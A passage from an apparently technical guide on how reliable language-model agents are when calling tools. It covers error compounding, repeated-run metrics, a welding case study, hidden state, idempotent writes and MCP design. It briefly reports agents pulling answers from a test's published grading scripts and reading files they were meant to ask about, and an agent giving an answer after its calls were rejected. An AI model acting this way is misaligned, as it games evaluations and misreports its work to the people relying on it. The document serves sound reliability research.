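To complete 99% of eight-call tasks without an error, the model would need to get about 99.87% of its calls right. Few tests are large enough to distinguish that rate from 98%.

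The formula gives the probability of a flawless run, which can be lower than the probability of a right answer. If the model gets the wrong figure for RV-05, it will still name RV-08 as the highest station unless that figure exceeds 6.8. However, any wrong figure changes the average of all eight stations.

### When errors are not independent

A model can sometimes repair an error. Suppose 80% of failed calls return an error message, and the model retries each of those calls once, with the same 0.98 chance of success. The chance of success per call rises to about 0.996, and the chance that all eight calls succeed rises from 85% to about 97%.

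Models often don't recover when a step fails. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and sorted the failures of 14 models by type. On average, 80% of the failures were runs in which the agent did not recover from a rejected call, an unmet condition or a search that found nothing. Some agents carried on as if the call had worked.

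Errors can also repeat across calls. A model that misreads the user's question and enters 2024 as the year will probably do so for all eight stations. The eight calls then succeed or fail together, and the chance that all are right is close to 0.98 instead of 0.85. But repeating the calls is a poor check, because the model will probably enter 2024 again.

Dependence between calls reduces reliability most when one call uses the result of another. In the question about bearings at Ontario Power Generation, for example, if the first call returns the wrong part number, the second returns the wrong stock figure even if it is made correctly.

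Noorain and colleagues measured how quickly such errors build up. They made chains of one to eight calls in which each function takes a whole number and returns another, using a formula hidden from the model. Whether the number is odd or even determines which function the model should call next. In one condition, the model saw a correct history before each call. In the other, it continued from its own earlier calls, including the wrong ones. The table gives the share of correct calls for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

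| Calls in the chain | With a correct history | With its own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% |

Accuracy fell slowly as the conversation grew when the model was given a correct history, but when it worked from its own history, it had lost about 69% of that accuracy by the sixth call. A test that gives the model a correct history before each call can therefore make it look much more reliable than it will be in use. Stronger models lost much less accuracy, and Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 calls based on its own history.

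The scoring exaggerates how badly the small model performs after a mistake. Once it has called a wrong function, it has a different number from the reference solution and cannot work out the right one. None of the 869 calls that followed an error matched the reference. When Noorain and colleagues instead checked whether each call followed correctly from the number the model had, accuracy after an error was only 15% lower than before for Llama 3.1 8B, and 32% lower for another small model. Most of the loss came from the wrong number being passed from call to call. This distinction is useful for improving the model, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

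### Success on every run

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their attempts at ten tasks. One always completes the same eight tasks and fails the other two, while the other has an 80% chance of completing each task. If they attempt every task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks, and the second does on only about 33% on average (0.8⁵).

Researchers distinguish these cases by running each task *k* times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses pass^k for the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. The metric pass@k usually means the probability that at least one succeeds, so it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. For a user who relies on an agent every day, pass^k matters more.

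Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Qwen by about 15 points on average and by almost 37 points on consistency. Qwen completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but could do few of them dependably.

Difficulty also varies widely between tasks. Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on 47.5% of tasks and averaged about 36% success on the rest. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them.

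A single run cannot show whether an agent completes a task reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task in one category right on all three attempts.

Repeating a run is a useful safeguard if the agent's mistakes vary between runs. If each run independently has an 80% chance of being right and the wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer out of five will be right at least 94% of the time. If the agent makes the same mistake in every run, the most common answer will be wrong, and the agreement between runs will make it look more trustworthy.

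### The welding study

The welding experiment by Ajenifujah and colleagues at the University of Michigan and General Motors contains several persistent errors of this kind. Ultrasonic welding joins thin pieces of metal, such as the connections in a lithium-ion battery, by pressing them together and vibrating one against the other. The welding tool wears out, and workers on the factory floor can't easily see the damage. Four sensors record each weld, software reduces the signals to 624 numbers, and two trained classifiers use these numbers to label the tool as new, worn or damaged and the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

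The researchers wrapped this software in ten functions without changing it. Three find and read files, one, `load_cycle`, loads the data for a weld, and six return results for the loaded weld, such as the classifier's label or a summary of each sensor's signal.

Ordinary code computed the reference answers from the same classifiers, and an agent's answer had to match exactly. A wrong classification could not count against an agent, so every failure came from how the agent gathered and combined the results. For the same reason, a high score does not show that the answers were physically correct. In a strict test on unfamiliar conditions, the tool classifier was right 92.2% of the time and the surface classifier only 56.8%.

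All six models correctly answered every question about a single weld. The harder questions mostly covered eight welds, and each model attempted each of those questions three times, for 18 attempts per question.

| Question | Correct attempts out of 18 |
|---|---|
| How many welds have a tool classification with confidence below 0.99? | 18 |
| Which sensor differs most between two given welds? | 17 |
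| Which weld has the largest displacement signal? | 15 |
| Which is the first weld whose tool is not new? | 14 |
| Which weld is most likely to have a worn tool? | 13 |
| Which weld has the most confident surface classification? | 13 |

The perfect score on the counting question is weak evidence, because the right answer was zero. An agent that read only one weld would also have answered zero.

The share of correct answers ranged from 39% to 100% across the models. The researchers also rewrote three of the questions in 27 ways, from a bare instruction to a long story with a distracting detail.

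| Model | Original questions, out of 18 | Rewritten questions | Cost per rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98.8% | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 98.8% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 88.9% | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 85.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 71.6% | $0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 54.3% | $0.05 |

Longer wording did not consistently lower accuracy. Opus 4.7 scored below the two cheaper Claude models because of one question about the most worn tool. Five of the eight welds had a probability of almost exactly 1, and the question told the agent to choose the first one listed in a tie. Opus sometimes ignored this rule because the probabilities differed by about three billionths. Giving Opus and Sonnet extra time to reason changed nothing, but the researchers tried this only on questions both models already answered correctly.

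Most of the 15 audited failures came from missing or wrongly combined results, and one from invented arguments. In nine of the failures, the agent named the first weld on the list, and in all nine it had loaded all eight welds before reading any results.

### Hidden state and parallel calls

The six reading functions act on whichever weld the agent loaded last, rather than taking a weld as an argument. Their results therefore depend on something that isn't in the call, which developers call hidden state. Each reading belongs to the right weld if the agent reads each weld before loading the next, but if it loads all eight first, every reading describes the last one.

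GPT-4.1 made this mistake when it looked for the first weld whose tool was not new. It loaded all eight welds, classified only the last, and wrongly answered with the first weld on the list. It did the same in all three attempts, using only nine of its 60 allowed calls each time. The rule for ties may explain some similar answers to other questions, because an agent that reads the last weld eight times gets eight identical values, and the rule then selects the first weld.

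By default, OpenAI's models can make several calls in one reply, known as parallel calls. This is convenient for independent look-ups, such as the river stations, but it lets the model commit to a whole series of loads before it has seen any result. In October 2026, the researchers switched parallel calls off, limiting GPT-4.1 to one call per turn. It was then correct in all 60 attempts, compared with 25 of 60 under the default setting.

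The change makes the agent slower and its input larger, and it wouldn't fix every failure. In seven of its eight calls, o4-mini, the agent that invented arguments, passed made-up sensor values to a function that takes no arguments. The harness rejected each of those calls with an error message, but the agent named a weld anyway. It made 87 such calls across the rewritten questions.

### The interface or the model?

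GPT-4.1 was the same model in both tests, so its 39% score reflected both the model and the interface. A developer who saw only that score might have paid for a more expensive model, when changing one setting was enough to fix the problem.

The interface was not the whole cause either, because the three Claude models answered all 54 of their original questions correctly with the same functions and unchanged settings. They worked out which weld was loaded from their own earlier calls.

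Wang identifies a harder case, in which two situations that need different actions look identical through the interface. Better reasoning cannot reliably solve this problem because the model never receives the information it needs. With the welding functions, the information was available, but only some of the models used it properly. Stronger models can therefore make up for hidden state in cases like the welding one, but the developer then depends on the model to track state that the function could have tracked itself.

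The evidence for the effect of parallel calls comes from one model and six questions. The researchers are now testing functions that name the weld in every call, which would show how many of the remaining errors come from the interface.

### Name the item in every call

Developers can use four kinds of redesign to reduce the number of decisions the model has to get right. Each has a different drawback, shown here for the river question.

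| Design | What the model still decides | What the system gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Name the item in every call | Which stations to look up, and how to combine the results | Little flexibility, but the model must copy each identifier correctly |
| One function for the whole batch | The substance, year and statistic | Questions the programmers did not foresee |
| A program that calls the functions | The whole procedure, in advance | The chance to react to each result before the next call |
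| A fixed order in ordinary code | Only what the code asks it | Tasks whose steps vary |

The smallest change is to have each call name the item it applies to. The authority's `get_station_mean` already takes the station as an argument, so its calls can run in any order or all at once. A welding function could similarly take the weld's number. The software might have to load the same data several times, but if a reading came from the wrong weld, the mistake would be visible in the call.

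MCP moved in the same direction in July 2026, when it replaced sessions with identifiers that the model passes as arguments. Under the previous version, server developers could choose whether to store information about each client between requests (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). One practical benefit of the change is that any copy of the server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

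An explicit identifier is safer than hidden state, but the model still has to copy it correctly, and *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) warns that it may not. The server can reject an identifier that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when the model has used a real one from the wrong task.

### One function for the whole batch

A function such as `rank_stations` lets the model make one call instead of eight. If each call succeeds with probability 0.98, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.85 to 0.98. Like any function that does more of the work, it covers fewer tasks.

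A middle option is to return the values for the whole batch and leave the last step to the model. Two functions would be enough for all six welding questions, one returning the classifiers' results for a list of welds and the other returning the sensor summaries. An agent that passed the full list could not skip a weld, but it could still combine the values wrongly, as in four of the 15 failures. With thousands of welds, the results would also be too long to return in full.

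### Programs that call the functions

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the predefined functions, and the harness runs it. For the river question, the program could be:

```python
means = {}
for i in range(1, 9):
    station = f"RV-{i:02d}"
    means[station] = get_station_mean(
        station_id=station, substance="nitrate", year=2025)

best = max(means, key=means.get)
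print(best, means[best])
```

The loop looks up all eight stations, ordinary code finds the maximum, and only the last line's output returns to the model. The model can no longer lose a value or attach it to the wrong station. But one mistake in the code now affects the whole task. In Python, `range(1, 9)` stops at 8, so a model that wrote `range(1, 8)` would leave out RV-08 and get the wrong station.

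The gains can be very large when tasks need many calls. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 tasks for *I-PTC* on simulated services such as calendars, maps and grocery delivery. In the main group, half the tasks took more than about 50 calls. If each call were correct 99% of the time, a run of 50 calls would be free of errors only about 61% of the time. *I-PTC* compared ordinary calls with programs that start from nothing each time and programs that keep their variables from one program to the next, as in a computational notebook.

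| Model | Ordinary calls | Programs, fresh start | Programs, variables kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.9% | 37.3% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% |

The last column includes two other changes, which let the model look up function definitions when it needed them and added notes about past errors to the descriptions. In tests of two smaller models, keeping variables added 0.6 to 5.7 points, and several of those gains were small enough to be chance. Keeping variables helped most clearly with follow-up questions, where the number of calls per question fell from roughly 27–31 to 4–8 because the program could reuse data it already had.

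Keeping variables also brings back hidden state. About 61% of GPT-5.4's programs relied on something that an earlier one had created. If `means` still held the figures for 2024 when a user asked about 2025, a program could use the old figures without any error message. Mao and colleagues recognise this risk, but their follow-up tasks had only two turns each, which was too short to measure it.

Programs helped agents less in a Microsoft study, *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026). The study compared ordinary calls, programs restricted to the same functions, and the `bash` shell. It tested two strong models on simulated office work at a software company (TheAgentCompany) and on professional analysis in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents).

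| Test and model | Ordinary calls | Programs | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

Programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than ordinary calls but improved the score in only one of the four cases, probably because a typical program contained only two function calls and so had little to combine. The results therefore do not contradict those of Mao and colleagues, whose tasks often needed dozens of calls.

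The shell did best, but it removes the main safeguard of predefined functions, that the agent can do only what programmers have approved. During development, agents with a shell took answers from the test's published grading scripts and read the files of simulated colleagues instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the final runs. A program restricted to approved functions cannot take these shortcuts, although nobody has checked the code that combines the results.

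Not every model can write these programs reliably. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, programs matched or beat ordinary calls for 11 of 14 models, but GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models often wrote the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, so their programs failed to run. Among the smallest Qwen3.5 models that Mao and colleagues tested, programs helped only those with at least 4 billion parameters.

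Models can also leave out calls when they request many in parallel, a problem that programs with loops avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 could request 70 ordinary calls in one reply without leaving any out, but at 72 it made every call in only 75% of cases, and at 100 it never made them all. With programs, it made every call at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with ordinary calls.

The same study reports that programs do better on long chains, but this is weak evidence because its functions only returned the arguments they received. The model had to work out each intermediate value itself, so the study did not test whether a program passes real results correctly from one function to the next.

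Models can also learn to use programs better. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on example programs that group dependent calls, and its accuracy on a test with real MCP servers rose from 15.7% to 35.3%. Part of this gain did not depend on programs, since the same model reached 24.2% with a standard method that makes one call at a time.

HyperTool also recommends that a program stop and return a result to the model only when the result could change the plan, has an unexpected format or needs judgement. For example, a program that finds the distance between two places can look up both sets of coordinates and pass them directly to a distance function, because the model has no decision to make about the coordinates. Programs that ignore this rule can be slow. In one run of the fresh-start programs with GPT-5.4 mini, 39% of the time went on executing code, because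 a few programs had committed to trying every possibility before seeing any data.

### Fix the order in ordinary code

If the steps are always the same, programmers can write the sequence themselves and use the model only for the decisions that need it. *Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes EAA, a system that lets scientists choose how much of the sequence to fix in advance. EAA operates an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

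EAA supports three kinds of workflow. In the first, ordinary code runs the whole process and calls the model to answer narrow questions, such as whether two images show the same feature. In the second, the model runs the process while code adds certain steps automatically. In the third, the model chooses every step.

The team used the mixed arrangement to focus the microscope. The agent scans a thin line on a test sample, and software measures how wide the line appears, since a narrower line means a sharper image. The agent then moves the lens and takes a new image. Moving the lens also shifts the picture, so the next scan could miss the line. Software calculates the shift after every new image and gives it to the agent. If the programmers had offered this calculation as a function, the agent might not have called it.

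They were less strict about the order of the other steps. If the agent departs from the expected sequence, it gets a warning that it can ignore. In one experiment, the first scan was too blurred to show a clear line. The agent sensibly decided to scan again, which a hard rule would have blocked. It received the warning and carried on.

In a simulation, the best lens position was 3.5, and all five runs of the agent ended near it; the worst stopped at 3. The researchers compared these runs with one run of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses a statistical model to choose each new measurement. Bayesian optimisation took more measurements near the starting point and later moved away from the best position. This is weak evidence that the agent is better, because the researchers did not tune the standard method and had told the agent what step sizes to try.

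Every later measurement depends on the physical position of a lens, so naming every item in the call is not enough. EAA therefore avoids running calls at the same time, much like the setting that fixed GPT-4.1's errors. In a small test, the team told each of five models to take four images, one call at a time, and repeated the task ten times. Each model made all 40 calls correctly. However, a model with a true success rate of about 93% could also get a perfect score on 40 calls, and it would complete eight calls in a row only about 56% of the time.

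A fixed order of calls can't handle requests that nobody planned for, so EAA also has a mode in which the user and the agent talk. For example, one user pasted a screenshot of part of a cell sample and asked for a scan of that area, without giving any coordinates. The agent found the place in a larger image and scanned it. The user then asked for three finer scans with at most 200 points in each direction. The agent worked out that the two finest scans would exceed this limit and reduced the area to fit.

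## Results, errors and side effects

The model's only information about the outcome of a call is what the harness adds to the conversation. If `get_station_mean` returns 6.8 without a unit, the model has to infer the unit, even if the database records it. If the connection drops while the server is booking a sampling visit, the model receives a timeout, which doesn't show whether the visit was booked.

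### What a read should return

`get_station_mean` could return a bare number, but a fuller result leaves less to guess:

```json
{
  "station_id": "RV-08",
  "substance": "nitrate_as_n",
  "year": 2025,
  "mean": 6.8,
  "unit": "mg/l of nitrogen",
  "samples_used": 12
}
```

If each result repeats the arguments of its call, the model is less likely to attach the value for station RV-08 to RV-07 when eight results arrive together. If a station has no accepted samples, the function can return `null` for the mean and 0 for the count, so that the model is less likely to read the missing mean as a concentration of zero.

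Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the developer can declare the structure of a function's results in an output schema. The server must then follow the schema, and the client should check that it does. The choice between JSON, XML and Markdown can also affect accuracy. Anthropic has found no format that works best for every task and model, so it recommends testing the formats.

### Results that are too long

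Suppose the authority installs sensors that log nitrate once a day and adds a `list_readings` function. A year of readings from eight stations has 2,920 rows, or 58,400 tokens at 20 tokens a row, and the harness resends them at every later turn. Claude Code limits each result to 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic recommends some combination of paging, filters, date ranges and truncation for any function that could return this much.

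Truncation is dangerous when the result doesn't show that anything is missing. Suppose `list_readings` returns only the first 100 rows, and a user asks on which day of 2025 nitrate peaked at RV-08. The peak was in November. The model receives 100 valid readings, from 1 January to 10 April, and names the highest of them. The programmers can prevent this by adding a few fields to the result:

```json
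{
  "rows_returned": 100,
  "rows_total": 365,
  "period_covered": "2025-01-01 to 2025-04-10",
  "note": "Incomplete. For the highest reading of the year, call get_station_peak."
}
```

The note follows Anthropic's advice to tell the model what to do when a result is truncated, such as running several narrow searches instead of one broad search.

Developers can also let the model choose how much detail a function returns. In Anthropic's Slack example, a function returns a conversation in 206 tokens in its detailed form and 72 in its concise form, which leaves out the identifiers the model needs to fetch the replies. If the model always starts with the concise form and needs the identifiers in a share *q* of cases, it uses 72 + 206*q* tokens on average. This is fewer than always requesting the detailed form if *q* is below about 65%, not counting the extra turn.

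### Codes, names and empty results

A model can copy "RV-08" more reliably than a random code of 32 characters. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that replacing such codes with meaningful names or sequential numbers starting from zero made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks because it made things up less often.

This advice conflicts with the Model Context Protocol's advice on identifiers that keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket. The protocol recommends codes with no visible structure, because structure encourages guessing. If a server doesn't check who is calling, anyone with the code can use the basket, so the code has to be long and random. A harness could follow both recommendations by storing the long codes and showing the model short numbers instead.

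Empty results are often ambiguous. If an agent asks for the open alerts at "RV-8" and gets an empty list, this could mean that the station has no alerts or that no station has that code. A model that assumes the station exists will tell the user there are no alerts. The function should return an error for an unknown station and an explicit count of zero for a known station with no alerts.

A list of permitted values in the schema would block "RV-8", but it can't cover identifiers that change every day, such as alert identifiers. MCP's guidance is that the server should also return an error describing the problem when an identifier has expired. For example, the model can then create a new basket instead of concluding that the old one is empty.

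### Error messages

MCP separates two kinds of error. Protocol errors are problems with the request itself, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Clients may pass these to the model, but the model is less likely to be able to fix them. Execution errors include invalid arguments, outages and broken business rules, and clients should pass these to the model. In MCP's example, the server rejects a departure date that isn't in the future and includes the current date in the error message.

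Suppose a user asks the river authority's agent for the mean in 2026, which the database does not yet cover:

| Error message | Likely next step |
|---|---|
| "Error 422" | The model guesses what went wrong |
| "Invalid year" | The model tries other years |
| "No data for 2026. The database covers 2016 to 2025." | The model may report 2025 instead |
| "No data for 2026. The database covers 2016 to 2025. Ask the user before using another year." | The model asks the user |

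The third message describes the problem accurately but could lead to a wrong answer, because the easiest way to make the call valid is to change the question. A temporary outage needs a different message that tells the model to repeat the same call.

There is little evidence that better error messages help. Anthropic gives no figures for their effect, and the model in Sigdel and Baral's controlled test was too weak to finish any task. A good message also helps only if the model acts on it. In the welding study, o4-mini named a weld even though the harness had rejected its calls.

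### A write whose reply never arrives

An agent can safely repeat a read, but repeating a write may change something twice. Suppose a user asks for a sampling visit to RV-08 on 14 January:

1. The model calls the function that schedules visits.
2. The server books the visit.
3. The server sends its reply.
4. The connection fails before the reply arrives, and the harness reports a timeout.

If the connection had failed before the server booked anything, the model would have received the same timeout. The model should call again if the server has not booked the visit and stop if it has.

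This is the problem Wang identified, which better reasoning cannot reliably solve. Let *q* be the share of such timeouts in which the booking went through, and *r* the probability that the model retries. The chance of a wrong outcome, either two visits or none, is

*q*·*r* + (1 − *q*)·(1 − *r*).

The error rate is linear in *r*, so the best policy is either always or never to retry, and the lowest error rate is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. If 70% of timed-out bookings went through, the best policy is never to retry, which still leaves the user without a visit in the other 30% of cases.

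Earlier versions of MCP let a client resume a broken stream and collect the missing reply. The July 2026 version removed that feature, so the client must send the call again as a new request with a new identifier (Model Context Protocol lists this among the major changes), and the server can't use the identifier to recognise the repeat. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but by then it may already have completed an action such as booking a visit.

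### The formal condition and its two cures

Wang states the general problem formally in the paper that introduces AFT-Bench, a set of tests for function interfaces. Let *h* and *h*′ be two histories, meaning two versions of what has happened so far. Let *O*(*h*) be what the interface shows the model after *h*, and *S*(*h*) the set of safe next actions. The interface is ambiguous if

*O*(*h*) = *O*(*h*′) and *S*(*h*) ∩ *S*(*h*′) = ∅.

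The model receives the same information in both histories, but no action is safe in both. In the river example, the server booked the visit in *h* but not in *h*′. The model receives a timeout in either case, but the safe action is to stop in *h* and to call again in *h*′.

Whether the agent has an action that is safe whether or not the timed-out call took effect depends on its other functions. The river authority has a function that lists open alerts, so after a timeout while creating an alert, the agent can safely check the list. It has no function that lists visits, so the agent can't check for a visit this way. The agent can also safely hand the problem to a person, if it is allowed to, but the user then has to do the checking.

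Developers can remove the ambiguity by revealing the state, so that *O*(*h*) and *O*(*h*′) differ. For example, the authority could add a function called `list_visits`, or one that returns the status of an earlier request.

They can also make it safe to call again in both histories. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an alert's threshold to 10 mg/l is idempotent, but creating an alert or booking a visit is not. Programmers can make a booking idempotent with a key, a unique code that the harness attaches to each intended action. The server stores the key with the booking. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the original booking instead of making another. The harness should create the key, because a model might write a new one when it retries.

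A related technique, the guarded write, protects against changes by other people. The write includes the version of the record the agent read, and the server refuses it if the record has changed since. For example, suppose the agent reads that a visit is on 14 January, and a colleague then moves it to 21 January. If the agent tries to cancel the visit because the user is busy on the 14th, the server refuses the cancellation.

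### What AFT-Bench measured

Wang changed only the interface in each comparison and kept the task, starting data, failure and model the same. The harness introduced the failures, for example by dropping a reply after the server had saved a change. It scored each run from the saved data and a log of events instead of the agent's final message, and counted a refusal as correct when the task called for one.

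Three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) each ran six workloads, which produced 2,385 rows of results. The table gives the main effects on reliability, in percentage points.

| Added to the interface | Failure | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against repeated writes | Reply lost after the change | 56.9 fewer duplicates | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| Guarded writes | Data or permissions changed | 50.0 fewer unsafe changes | 30.6 to 68.1 |
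| A check of the final state | Server reports the wrong outcome | 27.8 fewer wrong final reports | 18.1 to 37.5 |
| A way to resume a call | Temporary interruption | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| Stored progress | Running process loses its memory | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |

The two recovery results follow largely from the experiment's design. The harness interrupted each run in a way that one mechanism could repair, and the comparison runs lacked that mechanism. With every model, all runs with the mechanism recovered and all runs without it failed. This confirms that the mechanisms work and that a stronger model can't replace them, but it doesn't show how much a real service would gain from them.

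The duplicate result depends more on the models' behaviour. A 56.9-point reduction means at least 56.9% of runs with the weaker interface ended in a duplicate, so the models often retried without knowing whether the change had gone through. The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models, but Wang does not give separate figures.

The effect of checking the final state varied most between models. The check reduced wrong final reports by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT, which was already more cautious about claiming success. These comparisons are tentative because they rest on only eight groups of tasks. In a separate test where only part of a change had gone through, the check raised the accuracy of final reports by 51.9 points across 27 pairs of runs.

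Most of the tests used simulated services. Wang repeated the tests of duplicates and unsafe changes on a real database, SQLite. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes there, and the stronger ones produced none. Wang did not measure how often these failures happen in practice. If a service handles 100,000 writes a year and loses the reply to one in 1,000, the reduction would amount to about 57 fewer duplicates a year. Whether that justifies the work depends on what a duplicate does, such as sending an extra alert or making an extra payment.

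### Checking before retrying

Developers often can't change the service behind a function, but they can change the code that calls it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code around each function. It works like this:

1. The wrapper sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply clearly shows success or failure, the wrapper passes it on.
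3. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the intended change is there. The check only reads data, so it is safe to repeat.
4. If the change is there, the wrapper reports success. If it is missing, the wrapper sends the call again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again.

The check has to cover the whole change. An invoice record may exist but lack its amount, so finding the record is not enough.

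The experiment compared the wrapper with an agent told to retry after an error without checking. One task was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulated services lost replies, returned old data, saved only part of a change or reported conflicts. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had been sent. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite ran each combination 25 times, for 300 runs.

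| Task | Faults | Success, retry only | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

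The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six settings. Only four of the reductions are statistically significant, although the paper's summary says all six are. In the invoice results at the highest fault level, the retry-only agent succeeded in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76%, which shows why a test should count side effects.

The wrapper still left duplicates in up to a fifth of runs. A server that never acted twice on the same key should have prevented them, so either the simulated services sometimes acted twice, or the agent sometimes issued the same action as a new call. The key is computed from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the time period, so a welcome message that the model reworded before sending again would get a new key. Checks can also fail when a service takes time to show a change. If a new visit takes 30 seconds to appear in the list and the wrapper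 checks after five, it will treat the booking as failed.

Mansoor and colleagues tested separately which part of the wrapper mattered most, using the customer task at the medium fault level. The retry-only agent succeeded in about 58% of runs and made duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and made duplicates in 20%. The full wrapper succeeded in 72% and made duplicates in 28%. Checking therefore provided most of the benefit, while retrying gave each call another chance to go wrong. The gap between the two versions that check is small enough to be due to chance. The baseline was also weak because its instructions forbade checking, which a stronger model might do without being told.

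### Stated preconditions and effects

An agent can also cause harm by acting too early, for example by cancelling a visit before finding out which one the user means. A schema lists a function's arguments but does not state what must happen before the call or what the call changes. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, add this information in a contract for each function. For the river authority, two contracts might be:

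| Function | Requires | Produces | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_visits` | Station | Visit identifier | Low |
| `cancel_visit` | Visit identifier | Cancelled visit | High |

Ordinary software compares the contracts with what the agent already has and shows the model only the function that leads towards the goal. Here the model would not see `cancel_visit` until it had a visit identifier.

Writing contracts by hand for a large library is slow, so the researchers had language models infer them from documentation and records of past runs. They tested the contracts on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a library of 100 functions. The table gives averages for four models.

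| What the model sees | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 functions | 77.5% | 1.46 | 26,172 |
| Five functions chosen by keyword | 62.0% | 2.27 | 4,482 |
| One function, hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 0.01 | 2,532 |
| One function, inferred contracts | 98.0% | 0.02 | 2,528 |

The records of past runs were essential, because contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation alone revealed the right next function in only 84.1% of 283 steps. For example, several models concluded that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next function needed the identifier of one event. The records showed that the search also returned this identifier.

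Most of the gain came from choosing the right function rather than from preventing early actions, which were already rare (0.027 per task with all 100 functions visible). When the model sees only one function, the software has already made the choice, so the result is good evidence that software can direct a task whose steps are known in advance. It is weaker evidence for unfamiliar tasks, because the records came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. The functions returned simulated results, so the experiment did not test real side effects. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk functions, such as those that send or delete something.

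### Long-running calls in MCP

A slow call is more likely to lose its connection before it finishes. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an official extension for such calls. The July 2026 revision moved this feature out of the core protocol. The server can immediately return a task identifier, and the client then checks the task's status at intervals. A task can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled.

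The server must store the task before it returns the identifier, so a client that has the identifier can always find the task until it expires. Clients should save the identifier so they can continue after a crash. They can safely repeat status checks. An earlier draft used one request to check the status and submit the user's input, but the designers separated the two so that a retry could not submit the input twice (Model Context Protocol design proposal).

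Some of the rules could mislead a developer. A task counts as completed even if the function returned an error, so the client has to read the result as well as the status. Cancelling a task only requests that it stop, and the server may finish the work anyway. The server may also delete a task once its stated lifetime ends, and the client can then no longer get the outcome from it.

The extension does not handle a lost first reply. If the connection fails before the task identifier arrives, the client cannot check on the task. The protocol has no way to list tasks, because a poorly protected list could expose other users' work. The client can only send the call again, which may start a second task.

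MCP also lets a server pause a call to ask the user for confirmation or a missing value. The client then repeats the call with the answer (Model Context Protocol). The authority could use this to ask the user to approve a visit before booking it, but the reply to an approved booking call can still be lost.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published two months before the revision, notes that MCP does not enforce idempotency and that developers often overlook it. The revision's list of changes does not include an idempotency key for ordinary calls. Developers therefore have to decide which writes need a key, store the keys on the server and provide a function for checking what happened. The river authority would need to add a key to the function that schedules visits and write `list_visits`.
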